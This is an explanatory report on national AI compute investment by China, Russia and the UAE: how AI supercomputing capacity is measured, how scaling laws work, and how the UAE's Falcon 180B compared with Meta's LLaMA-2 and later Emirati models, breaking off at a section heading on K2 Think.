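# Chinese, Russian and UAE investment in AI supercomputing and the competition for frontier AI capability

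## What is AI supercomputing capacity, and why do governments pay for it?

AI supercomputing capacity consists of the specialised chips, the links between them, and the power supply and cooling that developers need to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. People in the field call the computing power this hardware provides "compute". An AI supercomputer, or AI cluster, is a set of many AI chips connected by fast links so that they can work together on one job. American companies own most of the largest ones. Since about 2023, several governments, including those of China, Russia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), have tried to build or attract capacity of their own.

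Announcements from China, Russia and the UAE came within about five weeks of each other in 2023. On 6 September the Technology Innovation Institute, a state laboratory in Abu Dhabi, released Falcon 180B, a large language model that others could download and run. Around the same time the Russian press reported plans for several large new supercomputers. On 8 October China's industry ministry and five other government bodies issued a plan with a national computing target for 2025. The UAE had released a finished model, while the Russian and Chinese plans were for hardware that mostly did not exist yet. Comparing them therefore requires units of measurement and attention to what the hardware is for.

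### Scientific machines and AI machines

Governments have bought supercomputers for decades, mostly for physics, weather and nuclear weapons work, and in 2019 government machines were still the largest ones suitable for AI. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset of about 500 systems starting in 2019, when the leader was Summit, a US Energy Department machine with 27,648 Nvidia chips. It defines an AI supercomputer as a system that uses chips suited to AI training, sits on one campus, and reaches at least 1% of the performance of the leading system of its day. That threshold rose about 2.5-fold a year between 2019 and 2025.

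AI supercomputers differ most obviously from scientific ones in their chips. A scientific machine can run entirely on central processors (CPUs), which handle varied instructions well. AI chips, most of them descended from graphics processors (GPUs), use their area to multiply large grids of numbers in parallel, because that is most of what a neural network does.

AI supercomputers also use less precise numbers than those used for scientific simulation. Simulations usually need 64-bit numbers because small rounding errors build up over millions of steps, but neural networks work with much lower precision. Developers moved from 32-bit to 16-bit formats in the late 2010s and have since moved partly to 8-bit. Shorter numbers take up less memory, and an AI chip can process far more of them per second.

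Links between chips matter more to both kinds of machine than to an ordinary cloud data centre, where most servers do unrelated jobs. Training a frontier model uses tens of thousands of chips, which must keep exchanging intermediate results. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, notes that communication overhead grows at that scale, leaving arithmetic units idle while they wait for data. Pilz and colleagues assume that a training run achieves 40% of the chips' theoretical speed on average.

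Companies' share of the computing performance in the Pilz dataset rose from less than 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025. The leading system in March 2025 was Colossus, built by Elon Musk's company xAI. It had 200,000 Nvidia chips, used hardware worth an estimated $7 billion and required about 300 megawatts of power. El Capitan, the largest publicly owned machine, had 22% of Colossus's performance and cost about $600 million.

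The best-known ranking of supercomputers, the TOP500, is a poor guide to AI capacity. Published twice a year since 1993, it ranks machines by their speed on Linpack, a test that involves solving linear equations in 64-bit arithmetic. In June 2026 a Chinese machine, LineShine, took first place. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) gives its score as 2.198 exaflop/s (billion billion operations per second), achieved with Chinese-designed CPUs and no AI accelerators. On a mixed-precision test, which is closer to AI work, LineShine came fourth with 7.92 exaflop/s, less than half of El Capitan's 16.7. LineShine is good evidence that China can build a very large scientific computer around its own processors, but weak evidence about its AI capacity.

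Two older machines show how much the measures can differ. Microsoft's Eagle, which uses Nvidia H100 chips, and Japan's Fugaku, which uses CPUs, have similar Linpack scores, but Pilz and colleagues put Eagle ahead by almost a factor of seven on 8-bit arithmetic.

Taking part is also voluntary. Cloud companies have little reason to take a machine off paying work to run Linpack, and Chinese owners stopped submitting systems in 2022, presumably to avoid scrutiny and sanctions. The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* (2025) names China's national laboratories and a leading American university centre among those that boycott the list. The Chinese machine LineShine has since joined the list, but TOP500 (2026) reported no other big system from China in November 2026.

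A rough calculation shows the gap between the Top500 list and the world's stock of AI chips. Eagle has the 8-bit speed of about 14,600 H100s and scores 0.56 exaflop/s on Linpack. At the same ratio, Colossus, which is not in the top ten, would score more than three times as much as LineShine. All 500 machines on the November 2026 list total 19.57 exaflop/s, according to the Russian trade publisher Открытые системы in *Китай по-прежнему лидирует в рейтинге Top500* (2026). About half a million H100s would match that total at Eagle's ratio. At the start of 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's stock of AI chips at the equivalent of 15 million H100s, and the stock had passed that figure long before November.

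### The units, and what 100 megawatts buys

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. Training compute is measured in total FLOP, while a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second, and news reports often confuse the two. A chip's speed also depends on precision, the number of bits used to represent each number. One H100 can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second or 1,979 trillion 8-bit ones, so a ministry could accurately report two different speeds for the same data center.

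Analysts compare different chips by converting them to H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) divides a chip's advertised 8-bit speed by that of the H100. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) calculates that about 1.5 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips equal one H100 on this measure. One Huawei Ascend 910C equals slightly under 0.8 of an H100, though You and colleagues had to infer its 8-bit speed from its 16-bit speed. The unit has no official standard. Pilz and colleagues use an 8-bit version in one part of their paper and a 16-bit version in another, and they warn that it gives only a general sense of scale.

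Governments and developers often announce computing capacity in terms of electrical power rather than chips or FLOP per second. IT power is the peak power drawn by the computing equipment, excluding cooling and losses. An H100 draws about 1,275 watts, including its share of the server's power. Epoch AI multiplies this by 1.14 to account for network switches and other equipment outside the server, which gives 1,453 watts per chip. At that rate, a site with 100 megawatts of IT power can run about 69,000 H100s. The newer GB200 draws more power per chip but performs much more computation.

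| Chips installed | IT power per chip | Chips in 100 MW | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| All H100 | 1,453 W | 69,000 | 69,000 |
| About three H100s to every two GB200s | 1,710 W on average | 58,000 | 95,000 |
| All GB200 | 2,090 W | 48,000 | 121,000 |

The mixed row is Epoch AI's estimate of the Nvidia part of a large developer's fleet at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives 1.74 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, which disclosed 1.9 gigawatts at that date. That is a little over 900 per megawatt. The 90% interval is wide, from 1.25 to 2.19 million, even though OpenAI has published its power figures.

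The chip count also falls if the 100 megawatts covers the whole facility rather than just the IT equipment. Epoch AI finds that total power at large AI sites is 20–50% above IT power, and another Epoch AI analysis uses a ratio of 1.4 at peak operation. At that ratio, the all-H100 site would hold 49,000 chips instead of 69,000. Press releases seldom make clear whether a figure is for IT power or total facility power.

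Capacity estimates for planned sites are even less certain, because nobody knows which chips the sites will use. Epoch AI's cluster dataset lists a planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi at 20 million H100-equivalents, or 4,000 per megawatt. That is about four times the 2025 rate and depends on an assumption about 2030 chips. Epoch AI calls the figure "a very rough estimate" in a note to the dataset.

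Even a correct count of H100-equivalents measures only theoretical arithmetic speed. It leaves out memory, the links between chips and the software that keeps the chips in use. A country with less mature software will get less computing done with the same number of H100-equivalents.

### From computing to models

A model's parameters are the adjustable numbers inside it, and its training tokens are the words and word fragments it learns from. For the usual kind of language model, a simple rule gives the training compute:

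training compute in FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. Processing the token takes two, because the model multiplies by each parameter and adds the result to a running sum. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. If a model activates only some of its parameters for each token, only those count. The rule covers the final training run but not the experiments before it.

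Training Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion parameters, on 3.5 trillion tokens took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the rule above. The all-H100 site described earlier performs about 2.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second when running 16-bit arithmetic at 40% of peak, so it could in principle repeat the run in about 39 hours. A run spread over that many chips would probably be less efficient, but the order of magnitude is right.

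More compute lets developers train larger models on more data. Researchers at OpenAI (Kaplan and colleagues in 2020) and DeepMind (Hoffmann and colleagues in 2022) trained many models of different sizes and found regularities now known as scaling laws. As parameters and training data grow, a model's average error in predicting the next token falls along a smooth curve, so developers can forecast the error of a large run from small ones. In DeepMind's version, the error has a floor that remains at any scale, plus one part that shrinks with more parameters and another that shrinks with more data. Using ten times as many parameters and ten times as much data takes a hundred times the compute and cuts the removable error roughly in half. DeepMind's work also suggested that the best use of a fixed amount of training compute was about 20 tokens per parameter, which is very close to Falcon's ratio.

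More computing power therefore reliably reduces a model's prediction error, but each further reduction is expensive. Scaling laws do not predict which skills a model will have at a given error, or how useful people will find it. They treat data quality and training methods as fixed, although both keep improving, and they leave out the further training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant. A laboratory with better methods can therefore match a rival that has more chips, but how much better those methods must be is an empirical question that scaling laws cannot answer.

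Running the finished model, called inference, also takes compute. It uses about two FLOP per parameter per token, a third of the training rate, but continues for as long as people use the model. Once a model has processed more than three times as many tokens for users as it saw in training, inference has used more compute than training did. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its compute in 2025 about equally between inference and research and development. Epoch AI's earlier work found that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs.

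Inference also strains the hardware differently. Processing the user's text takes a lot of arithmetic. To write the answer, the chip must fetch the model's parameters from memory again and again, so memory speed tends to be the limit. A chip that looks weak in H100-equivalents may be quite competitive at writing answers.

### What governments are buying

A government that pays for national AI capacity, or "sovereign AI", may be buying the ability to train frontier models, the ability to run models on its own territory, or a business that rents computing to others. Officials tend to speak of these as one thing. The same building can serve all three purposes to some extent, but the sums involved are very different.

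Frontier training is the hardest use to sustain because it takes a large, tightly linked block of chips, and the size of that block keeps growing. If a state matched the world's leading machine and then stopped buying chips, its machine would have 40% of the leader's performance after one year, 16% after two and about 1% after five, based on the 2019–2025 trend. By then it would barely count as an AI supercomputer under the Pilz definition. The hardware cost of the leading system doubled about every year over the same period, and Pilz and colleagues projected that it would reach $14 billion by mid-2026. Splitting a training run across several sites, as Google and OpenAI have both reportedly done, makes it easier to find enough electricity but doesn't reduce the cost of the chips. A state also has to pay for the experiments that come before the final run.

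Running models within the country is a more modest aim, and probably a more realistic one for most governments. Requests from different users are independent of each other, so a country can spread them over many smaller sites and use older chips. It also doesn't need to train its own model if someone else has released a good one for download. Governments want this capacity partly to keep hospital or tax records under domestic law, and partly to protect themselves if a foreign supplier withdraws its service. However, most such projects depend on American-designed chips, and Pilz and colleagues point out that the US government could block the supply if it came to see the projects as a threat.

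Renting out capacity is closer to property development. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, and OpenAI alone has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, so there is demand for rented capacity. The all-H100 site described earlier would cost about $3.4 billion to build, based on Colossus's price per chip and Pilz and colleagues' figure of about $10 billion per gigawatt for the data centre itself. Epoch AI assumes that Anthropic paid about $1.95 per H100-equivalent per hour in 2024. At that rate, with every chip rented around the clock, the site would take in $1.2 billion a year before electricity and staff costs. That could be a decent business for a country with cheap power and investors willing to wait for returns, provided that rental prices hold up, but they were already falling in 2024.

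Hosting a data center does not automatically give a country the use of it, however. Epoch AI's entry for the Abu Dhabi campus lists American companies and G42, an Emirati AI company, as the expected users, so it would be a mistake to count all of its 20 million H100-equivalents as Emirati capacity to train models, even if all of them are built.

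## How good was Falcon 180B compared with Meta's LLaMA-2?

Falcon 180B was slightly better than LLaMA-2 70B on most of the tests that people used to compare downloadable models in September 2023, but clearly worse at school mathematics. LLaMA-2 70B was the largest model in a family that Meta had released seven weeks before Falcon 180B came out. Falcon took about four and a half times as much compute to train, and its small overall advantage is close to what scaling laws predict for that much extra compute.

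### Building Falcon

The Technology Innovation Institute (TII) is the applied research arm of the Advanced Technology Research Council, an Abu Dhabi government body. Its Falcon team started writing data and training software in August 2022 and began training models that December. Falcon 180B followed smaller models with 7 billion and 40 billion parameters. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (Almazrouei, Alobeidli and colleagues, 2023) describes the project in far more detail than OpenAI or Google gave for their best models at the time. The team mostly copied the design of Google's PaLM model and put its effort into the training data and into making thousands of rented chips work together.

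Most developers at the time mixed web text with curated sources such as books and scientific papers because they believed web text alone was too poor. But it is hard to collect trillions of tokens of curated text. TII started with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Its software extracted the text, kept pages in English, blocked known adult sites, discarded pages that failed simple rules about what normal writing looks like, and then removed duplicates in two passes. The resulting dataset, RefinedWeb, had about 5 trillion tokens.

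To check the method, the team trained small models of identical design on different datasets and compared their average accuracy on a set of language tests. At 3 billion parameters and 60 billion tokens, the model trained on raw web text scored 57.4%. Filtering the text raised the score to 58.2%, and removing duplicates raised it to 59.8%. The Pile, a curated collection, gave 57.9%. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) concludes that properly cleaned web text can match curated text by itself. RefinedWeb beat C4, an older cleaned web dataset, by only 0.2 points, which is well within the noise. Its main advantage was probably that it offered much more text of similar quality, since C4 was too small for a model the size of Falcon 180B. The tests also left out programming, where models trained on web text are likely to do badly. Of Falcon's training data, 84% came from the web and only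 3% was code.

The team also changed the attention mechanism, the part of the model that relates each token to earlier ones. When generating text, a model stores "keys" and "values" for every earlier token to avoid recomputing them. In the standard design, each of the many attention "heads" has its own set. Multiquery attention shares one set among all the heads, which saves a lot of memory with little loss of accuracy. TII split the model's layers across eight chips and used a variant with one set per chip. For a text of 2,048 tokens, this cut the memory Falcon 180B needed for keys and values from about 10 gigabytes to 335 megabytes. LLaMA-2 70B uses a very similar method, so the change gave TII no particular advantage over Meta.

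TII trained the model on up to 4,096 Nvidia A100s rented from Amazon's cloud. In 16-bit calculations, that many A100s are about as fast as 1,300 H100s, the next generation of chip, so the cluster was small compared with the 69,000-chip site described earlier. Amazon's network gave each chip a 50-gigabit connection, while Meta's own clusters had 200-gigabit ones. TII wrote its own training software, Gigatron, partly to cope with the slower connections. Gigatron split each layer of the model across eight chips and the stack of layers into eight blocks, then ran 64 copies of this setup on different text, using all 4,096 chips. Amazon did not tell customers which machines were near each other, so the team measured the connections and used the fastest ones for the parts that exchanged the most data. Faulty memory in individual A100s caused most of the hardware failures.

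### Four times the compute, or four and a half?

The Technology Innovation Institute (2023) announced that Falcon had "4 times the Compute Resources" of LLaMA-2. Estimating training compute as six operations per parameter per token gives a somewhat higher ratio. The figures for Meta's model come from *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023). Falcon's GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour) come from The Decoder's *Falcon 180B open-source language model outperforms GPT-3.5 and Llama 2* (2023).

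| | Falcon 180B | LLaMA-2 70B | Falcon ÷ LLaMA-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 180 billion | 70 billion | 2.6 |
| Training tokens | 3.5 trillion | 2 trillion | 1.75 |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | 8.4 × 10²³ | 4.5 |
| A100 GPU-hours | about 7,000,000 | 1,720,320 | 4.1 |
| Training tokens per parameter | 19 | 29 | 0.7 |

TII reports using 43,500 petaflop/s-days of training compute. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, so the total is again about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The announced "4 times" fits the ratio of GPU-hours better than the ratio of FLOP. Both measures are reasonable, because customers pay for GPU-hours and FLOP measure the arithmetic used to train the model.

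The two ratios differ because TII got slightly more work out of each chip. Dividing compute by chip time gives about 150 trillion operations per second for each of TII's A100s and 136 trillion for each of Meta's, or 48% and 43% of the chip's advertised 16-bit speed. TII's 7 million chip-hours is a round number, but even at 7.5 million its work per chip would have been slightly higher than Meta's. This is a good result, given that TII used a rented network with a quarter of the bandwidth per chip.

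Falcon 180B was trained on 19 tokens per parameter, almost exactly DeepMind's optimum of about 20, while LLaMA-2 70B was past the optimum at 29. Considering training alone, TII used its compute more efficiently. But training a smaller model for longer adds compute only once and saves compute every time someone uses the model. Falcon needs about 2.6 times as much arithmetic as LLaMA-2 70B to generate each token.

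With the compute it used for Falcon 180B, TII could have trained a 70-billion-parameter model on 9 trillion tokens, but it didn't have that much text and had decided not to use any text twice. It also didn't know how much text RefinedWeb would yield when it fixed the model's size, because the data processing finished only in early January 2023, after training of the series had begun. Almazrouei and colleagues later wrote that choosing a larger model over more training text made the larger Falcon models harder to deploy. They recommended training future models on at least 4–5 trillion tokens, and the larger ones on 10–15 trillion.

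DeepMind's scaling law also gives a rough idea of how much better Falcon should have been. With N for parameters and D for training tokens, its formula for a model's average prediction error is:

error ≈ 1.69 + 406 / N^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28

The first term is the irreducible error, and the other two add up to 0.231 for LLaMA-2 70B and 0.187 for Falcon 180B. Multiplying the compute by 4.5 removes about a fifth of the reducible error but lowers the total by only about 2%, from 1.92 to 1.88. DeepMind fitted the constants to its own models and data, so I would not rely on the second decimal place.

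 The formula does make a small lead on benchmarks unsurprising.

### A lead of 1.39 points

The claim that Falcon had passed LLaMA-2 rested mainly on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a ranking run by Hugging Face, the company whose site hosts most downloadable models. At the time, the leaderboard ranked models by their unweighted average score on four multiple-choice tests. ARC has grade-school science questions, HellaSwag involves choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage, MMLU covers knowledge in many subjects, and TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Hugging Face tested every model with the same software, from the research group EleutherAI. For each question, the software calculates the probability the model assigns to each possible answer and counts the most probable one as the model's choice.

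Falcon 180B averaged 68.74 on Hugging Face's leaderboard at launch, compared with 67.35 for LLaMA-2, according to KDnuggets' *Fasten Your Seatbelt Falcon 180B is Here*. In autumn 2023, Hugging Face added harder tests and reran the models on its leaderboard. *SOLAR 10.7B* (2023), a Korean paper about another model, lists the scores on each test after the change.

| Test | Falcon 180B | LLaMA-2 70B | Difference |
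|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 69.45 | 67.32 | +2.13 |
| HellaSwag | 88.86 | 87.33 | +1.53 |
| MMLU | 70.50 | 69.83 | +0.67 |
| TruthfulQA | 45.47 | 44.92 | +0.55 |
| *Average of these four* | 68.57 | 67.35 | +1.22 |
| WinoGrande (added) | 86.90 | 83.74 | +3.16 |
| GSM8K (added) | 45.94 | 54.06 | −8.12 |
| *Average of all six* | 67.85 | 67.87 | −0.02 |

Falcon's largest lead on the original four tests was on ARC, where it got 25 more of the 1,172 questions right. It led on all four tests, which makes pure luck less likely. Its lead disappeared once the average included GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, on which Falcon got about 107 fewer of the 1,319 questions right. A Hugging Face employee posting as clefourrier (2023), in *NEW! OpenLLMLeaderboard 2023 fall update*, described the original tests as mostly knowledge and some reasoning. If the ranking had included mathematics from the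 start, it would have shown a tie in September.

Falcon's training data may explain some of the weakness. Almazrouei and colleagues suspected that the large share of ordinary web text and the small share of technical text had lowered its MMLU score, and they wanted to train future models on much more code. Meta's tests of the earlier, smaller Falcon models support this explanation. Touvron and colleagues found that LLaMA-2 34B scored only 0.7 points higher than Falcon 40B on common-sense questions, but 24.2 against 12.6 on mathematics and 27.8 against 15.2 on code. Meta's model had about 70% more training compute in that comparison, so data cannot explain the whole gap.

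Scores from different papers are harder to compare than scores from the ranking, because small changes in method can matter more than the choice of model. Almazrouei and colleagues found that Falcon 180B scored 63.7% on ARC's harder questions in the usual format and 83.5% when the prompt listed the possible answers. They also reported that Falcon scored 76.4% on OpenBookQA, another science test, against 60.2% for LLaMA-2. That 16-point lead is not a reliable comparison, because the LLaMA-2 score came from Meta's paper and Falcon scored only 47.6% when the prompt didn't list the answers. Falcon's leads were smaller on tests where the format matters less, such as 84.9% against 82.8% on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, and 35.4% against 30.5% on HumanEval, a programming test.

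### GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM 2

The strongest models of 2023 were not available for download, so they did not appear on the Hugging Face ranking. The papers on Falcon and LLaMA-2 compare them on a few shared tests. The scores below come from those papers, except for LLaMA-2's WinoGrande score, which comes from Hugging Face. The mathematics ranges also use data from Hugging Face and Epoch AI.

| Test | Falcon 180B | LLaMA-2 70B | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 Large | GPT-4 |
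|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 70.6 | 68.9 | 70.0 | 78.3 | 86.4 |
| HellaSwag | 89.0 | 87.3 | 85.5 | – | 95.3 |
| WinoGrande | 87.1 | 83.7 | 81.6 | – | 87.5 |
| HumanEval (code) | 35.4 | 30–31 | 48.1 | – | 67.0 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 46–54 | 54–59 | 57.1 | 80.7 | 92.0 |

Falcon was roughly level with GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT. It was better at common-sense questions and worse at code. GPT-4 was well ahead on everything except WinoGrande, a test of choosing which of two words fits a sentence.

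TII also announced that Falcon was "on par" with PaLM 2 Large, Google's best model at the time. This holds for one group of about twenty language tasks from Google's paper, mostly reading and common sense, on which Falcon averaged 77.1 and PaLM 2 Large 77.5. The group did not include MMLU or mathematics, where PaLM 2 Large had a large lead. The Falcon paper's claim that the model was among the three best in the world depends on the same choice of tests.

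Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single capability index, which is less sensitive to such choices. Epoch AI's *Falcon-180B* page gives the model a score of 107, and its *Llama 2-70B* page gives Meta's model 106, the same as the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5. Claude 2, which Anthropic released that July, has 117, and GPT-4 has 122. When Falcon was released, it ranked sixth of the 23 models Epoch AI tracked.

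By December 2023 two Chinese models, Yi 34B and Qwen 72B, ranked above both Falcon and LLaMA-2 on Hugging Face's leaderboard, though Yi had less than a fifth of Falcon's parameters. Hugging Face later replaced the leaderboard because the tests had become too easy (Hugging Face, *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*). Falcon now ranks 213th of 248 on Epoch AI's index, where the best score is 173.

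### Who could run it, and on what terms

A model's parameters normally take up two bytes each, so just storing them takes 360 gigabytes of memory for Falcon 180B and 140 for LLaMA-2 70B. The Technology Innovation Institute's *falcon-180B* model card recommends at least 400 gigabytes and suggests a server with eight 80-gigabyte A100s. LLaMA-2 70B just fits on two. *A Review of Multi-Modal Large Language and Vision Models* (2024) gives a lower minimum for Falcon, 320 gigabytes, which is only possible with compressed parameters. It argues that even this defeats one of the main purposes of an open model, letting people run it on their own hardware. With parameters compressed to half a byte each, Falcon would still need 90 gigabytes, while LLaMA-2 70B would need 35, which an enthusiast could run on two good gaming cards.

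Most people who wanted to use Falcon therefore needed someone else to run it for them, and this was the one use that the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) restricted. TII's *Falcon 180B TII License Version 1.0* (2023) lets anyone use and modify the model free of charge, including for profit, but requires separate permission for "hosting use", which means offering customers shared access to the model, or to a modified version of it, through a programming interface. A start-up that wanted to sell access to Falcon by the token needed this permission, but a company that built Falcon into its own product did not. According to TII's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a cloud provider could also rent out machines on which a customer ran its own private copy.

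Meta's licence for LLaMA-2 restricted different companies. It allowed free commercial use, including hosting, unless a company's products had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model. Such a company had to ask Meta for a licence, which Meta could refuse. The threshold affected almost no one except a handful of Meta's largest rivals. Meta also forbade licensees to use the model's output to improve other language models. For an ordinary business, LLaMA-2 had easier licence terms and was cheaper to run.

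Open Future's *Falcon 180B, open source AI and control over compute* (2023) accuses both developers of "openwashing", since neither licence meets the established definition of open source. The standard Apache 2.0 licence used for the smaller Falcon 40B did meet it. Open Future points out that Amazon, whose cloud TII had used for training, was already offering Falcon to its customers, and suggests that the hosting clause protected Amazon's position. That is plausible, but the terms between TII and Amazon were not public, and TII may have wanted a share of hosting revenue. TII had already sought a share of revenue in its first terms for Falcon 40B, in May 2023, which included a 10% royalty on revenue above $1 million.

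### Safety tuning

A model trained only on web text continues whatever text it receives, including requests for harmful material. Developers train it further to turn it into an assistant. TII and Meta each released a raw "base" model and a chat version, but they put very different amounts of effort into the chat versions.

Meta spent several months on its chat models. It first trained them on example conversations, then used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers, a second model is trained to predict their preferences, and its predictions are used to adjust the chat model. Meta collected separate data on safety and had testers try to provoke bad behaviour. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) notes that the risks Meta targeted, such as crime, hateful content and unqualified medical advice, closely match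 the uses its licence prohibits. Meta also held back the 34-billion-parameter version because it lacked time to test it adequately. Human raters judged the chat models' answers to about 2,000 hostile prompts, although Touvron and colleagues warn that the rating standards probably favoured Meta's own models.

TII did much less than Meta. It tuned Falcon's chat version on three existing instruction and conversation datasets, Ultrachat, Platypus and Airoboros. Almazrouei and colleagues describe their chat models as "lightly tuned" demonstrations. They left alignment to future work and advised anyone deploying Falcon to add guardrails and test for bias and harm. The Technology Innovation Institute's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) consists of four short prohibitions, on breaking the law, harming minors or other living beings, spreading harmful falsehoods, and harassment.

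TII's chat version of Falcon 180B had only light tuning and no RLHF, so a business that wanted a dependable assistant had more work to do with Falcon than with LLaMA-2. The ranking could not show this, because its multiple-choice questions did not test how helpful or safe a model's own written answers were. TII had seen the problem in its own experiments with several tuned versions of Falcon 40B. Human raters least liked the version that scored best on a standard language benchmark. Some critics focused instead on the base model's lack of guardrails. DailyAI's *New Falcon 180B LLM is powerful but lacks guardrails* (2023) makes this criticism and calls the chat version "fine-tuned and sanitized". This complaint is less fair, because Meta's base model had not gone through safety tuning either.

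### Had the UAE caught up?

TII's announcement said that the release strengthened the UAE's "dominance in AI". A more modest claim, that a small, rich state had caught up with a leading American company, is partly justified. Seven weeks after Meta released its best open model, TII, a state laboratory in Abu Dhabi, released one that was at least as good on most language tests. Its team had built a very large dataset, written its own training system and used rented chips at least as efficiently as Meta used the chips it owned. Anyone with enough money could have rented 4,096 A100s, but very few organisations had openly released a model trained on that much compute.

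However, Meta was not at the frontier in 2023. Touvron and colleagues at Meta reported a large gap between LLaMA-2 70B and both GPT-4 and PaLM 2 Large. OpenAI released GPT-4 six months before Falcon 180B came out, and reportedly trained it with four to five times as much compute. The UAE had matched the best downloadable base model, but the best models overall were still well ahead, and Meta's chat version was more polished than Falcon's.

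A less flattering reading is that the UAE bought more American computing power and got a modest gain for it. The evidence supports this fairly well. Nvidia designed the chips, and Amazon owned the data centres. Falcon 180B used 4.5 times as much compute as LLaMA-2, but led it by 1.39 points, and that lead disappeared when the ranking included mathematics. TII could keep the finished model whatever happened afterwards, but it would again have needed someone to supply the chips to train another of that size.

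This reading is too harsh on TII's engineers. Meta also bought its chips from Nvidia, and the scaling formula suggests that nobody using 2022 methods should have expected much more from the extra compute. Better methods could get more from similar compute. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released at the end of 2024, took slightly less compute to train than Falcon 180B and was far stronger. But TII did not follow Falcon 180B with a larger model. Its next main release, in 2024, had 11 billion parameters and averaged 64.28 on the same six tests, according to Hugging Face's *Adding Evaluation Results*. The model in *Falcon-H1R* (2026) has only 7 billion parameters.

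## What AI models has the UAE built since Falcon 180B?

The UAE's strongest model since Falcon 180B is K2 Horizon 375B, which the Institute of Foundation Models at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi released on 3 September 2026. It is competitive with Chinese downloadable models at office work and using software tools, but clearly behind the best of them at difficult science. The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), which built Falcon, has turned to much smaller models.

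### Smaller Falcons

TII released the 11-billion-parameter Falcon 2 in 2024. *Falcon2-11B Technical Report* (2024) describes a text model and a second version that also accepts images. The largest Falcon 3 model, released later that year, had 10 billion parameters, and the Falcon-H1 series of May 2025 ranged from 0.5 to 34 billion.

Falcon-H1 also changed the design by running attention and state-space layers side by side in each block. Ordinary attention stores keys and values that take up more memory as a text gets longer. A state-space layer keeps a fixed-size summary that it updates with each token, which saves memory but tends to lose exact details. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) contrasts Falcon-H1's "parallel" hybrid with Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba that alternates between mechanisms and uses full attention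 in only 6 of its 24 layers. The memory saving matters most on phones and laptops, and for models that write out long reasoning before they answer.

TII's releases of October 2026 were more specialised still. Falcon-Emirati has 7 billion parameters, and Al-Ittihad's *الابتكار التكنولوجي" يطلق "فالكون إماراتي" ونماذج ذكاء اصطناعي عربية* (2026) reports that TII designed it for the vocabulary, idioms and cultural context of the Emirati dialect. *Introducing Falcon ASR* (Muneer, Saraf and Gundluru, 2026) announced a speech-recognition model a day after TII's own post on Falcon-Emirati. American and Chinese laboratories have little commercial reason to build a model for a dialect with so few speakers, so Emirati is a sensible niche for a state laboratory.

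TII trained the 34-billion-parameter Falcon-H1 on about 18 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, that took about 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, almost exactly as much as the much larger Falcon 180B.

### Why TII did not go past 180 billion parameters

The documented reason is that the larger Falcon models were hard to run, as Almazrouei and colleagues acknowledged in 2023. The 34-billion-parameter Falcon-H1 was trained closely in line with their advice to use more training text.

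Cost is another plausible reason, though this is an inference. Training another 180-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, the top of the range TII recommended, would have taken 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than four times the original run. Competition probably mattered too. In July 2024 Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, which took about ten times as much compute as Falcon 180B and was free to download. A somewhat larger Falcon would have been expensive to train and would still have trailed Llama.

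Limited access to chips is a weaker explanation. The United States tightened its rules on shipping advanced chips to the UAE in 2023, but TII had rented its chips from Amazon rather than importing them, and it still obtained the same amount of compute for the Falcon-H1 run in 2025. A shortage might explain why TII never attempted a run ten times larger, but it doesn't explain the move to 11 billion parameters.

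### Jais and the shortage of Arabic text

Jais, an Arabic-English model, came out a week before Falcon 180B. G42 built it with MBZUAI and the American chip company Cerebras. The first version had 13 billion parameters. The developers had only about 72 billion tokens of Arabic, too few for a model of that size, so they added nearly four times as much English and code, hoping that general skills would carry over to Arabic. In 2024 the Jais team also released versions adapted from Meta's LLaMA-2, including one with 70 billion parameters.

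The Arabic text that the Jais team collected may stay useful longer than the early models. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports that the Institute of Foundation Models' K2 Team reused the Jais collection, 902 million documents from web pages, books and news, in its training data. Arabic also made up about 24% of the text used to build the K2 Horizon tokenizer, which splits text into pieces called tokens. A tokenizer built from a lot of Arabic text splits Arabic words into fewer tokens, so the model needs less computation to process the language.

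### K2 Think and its disputed scores

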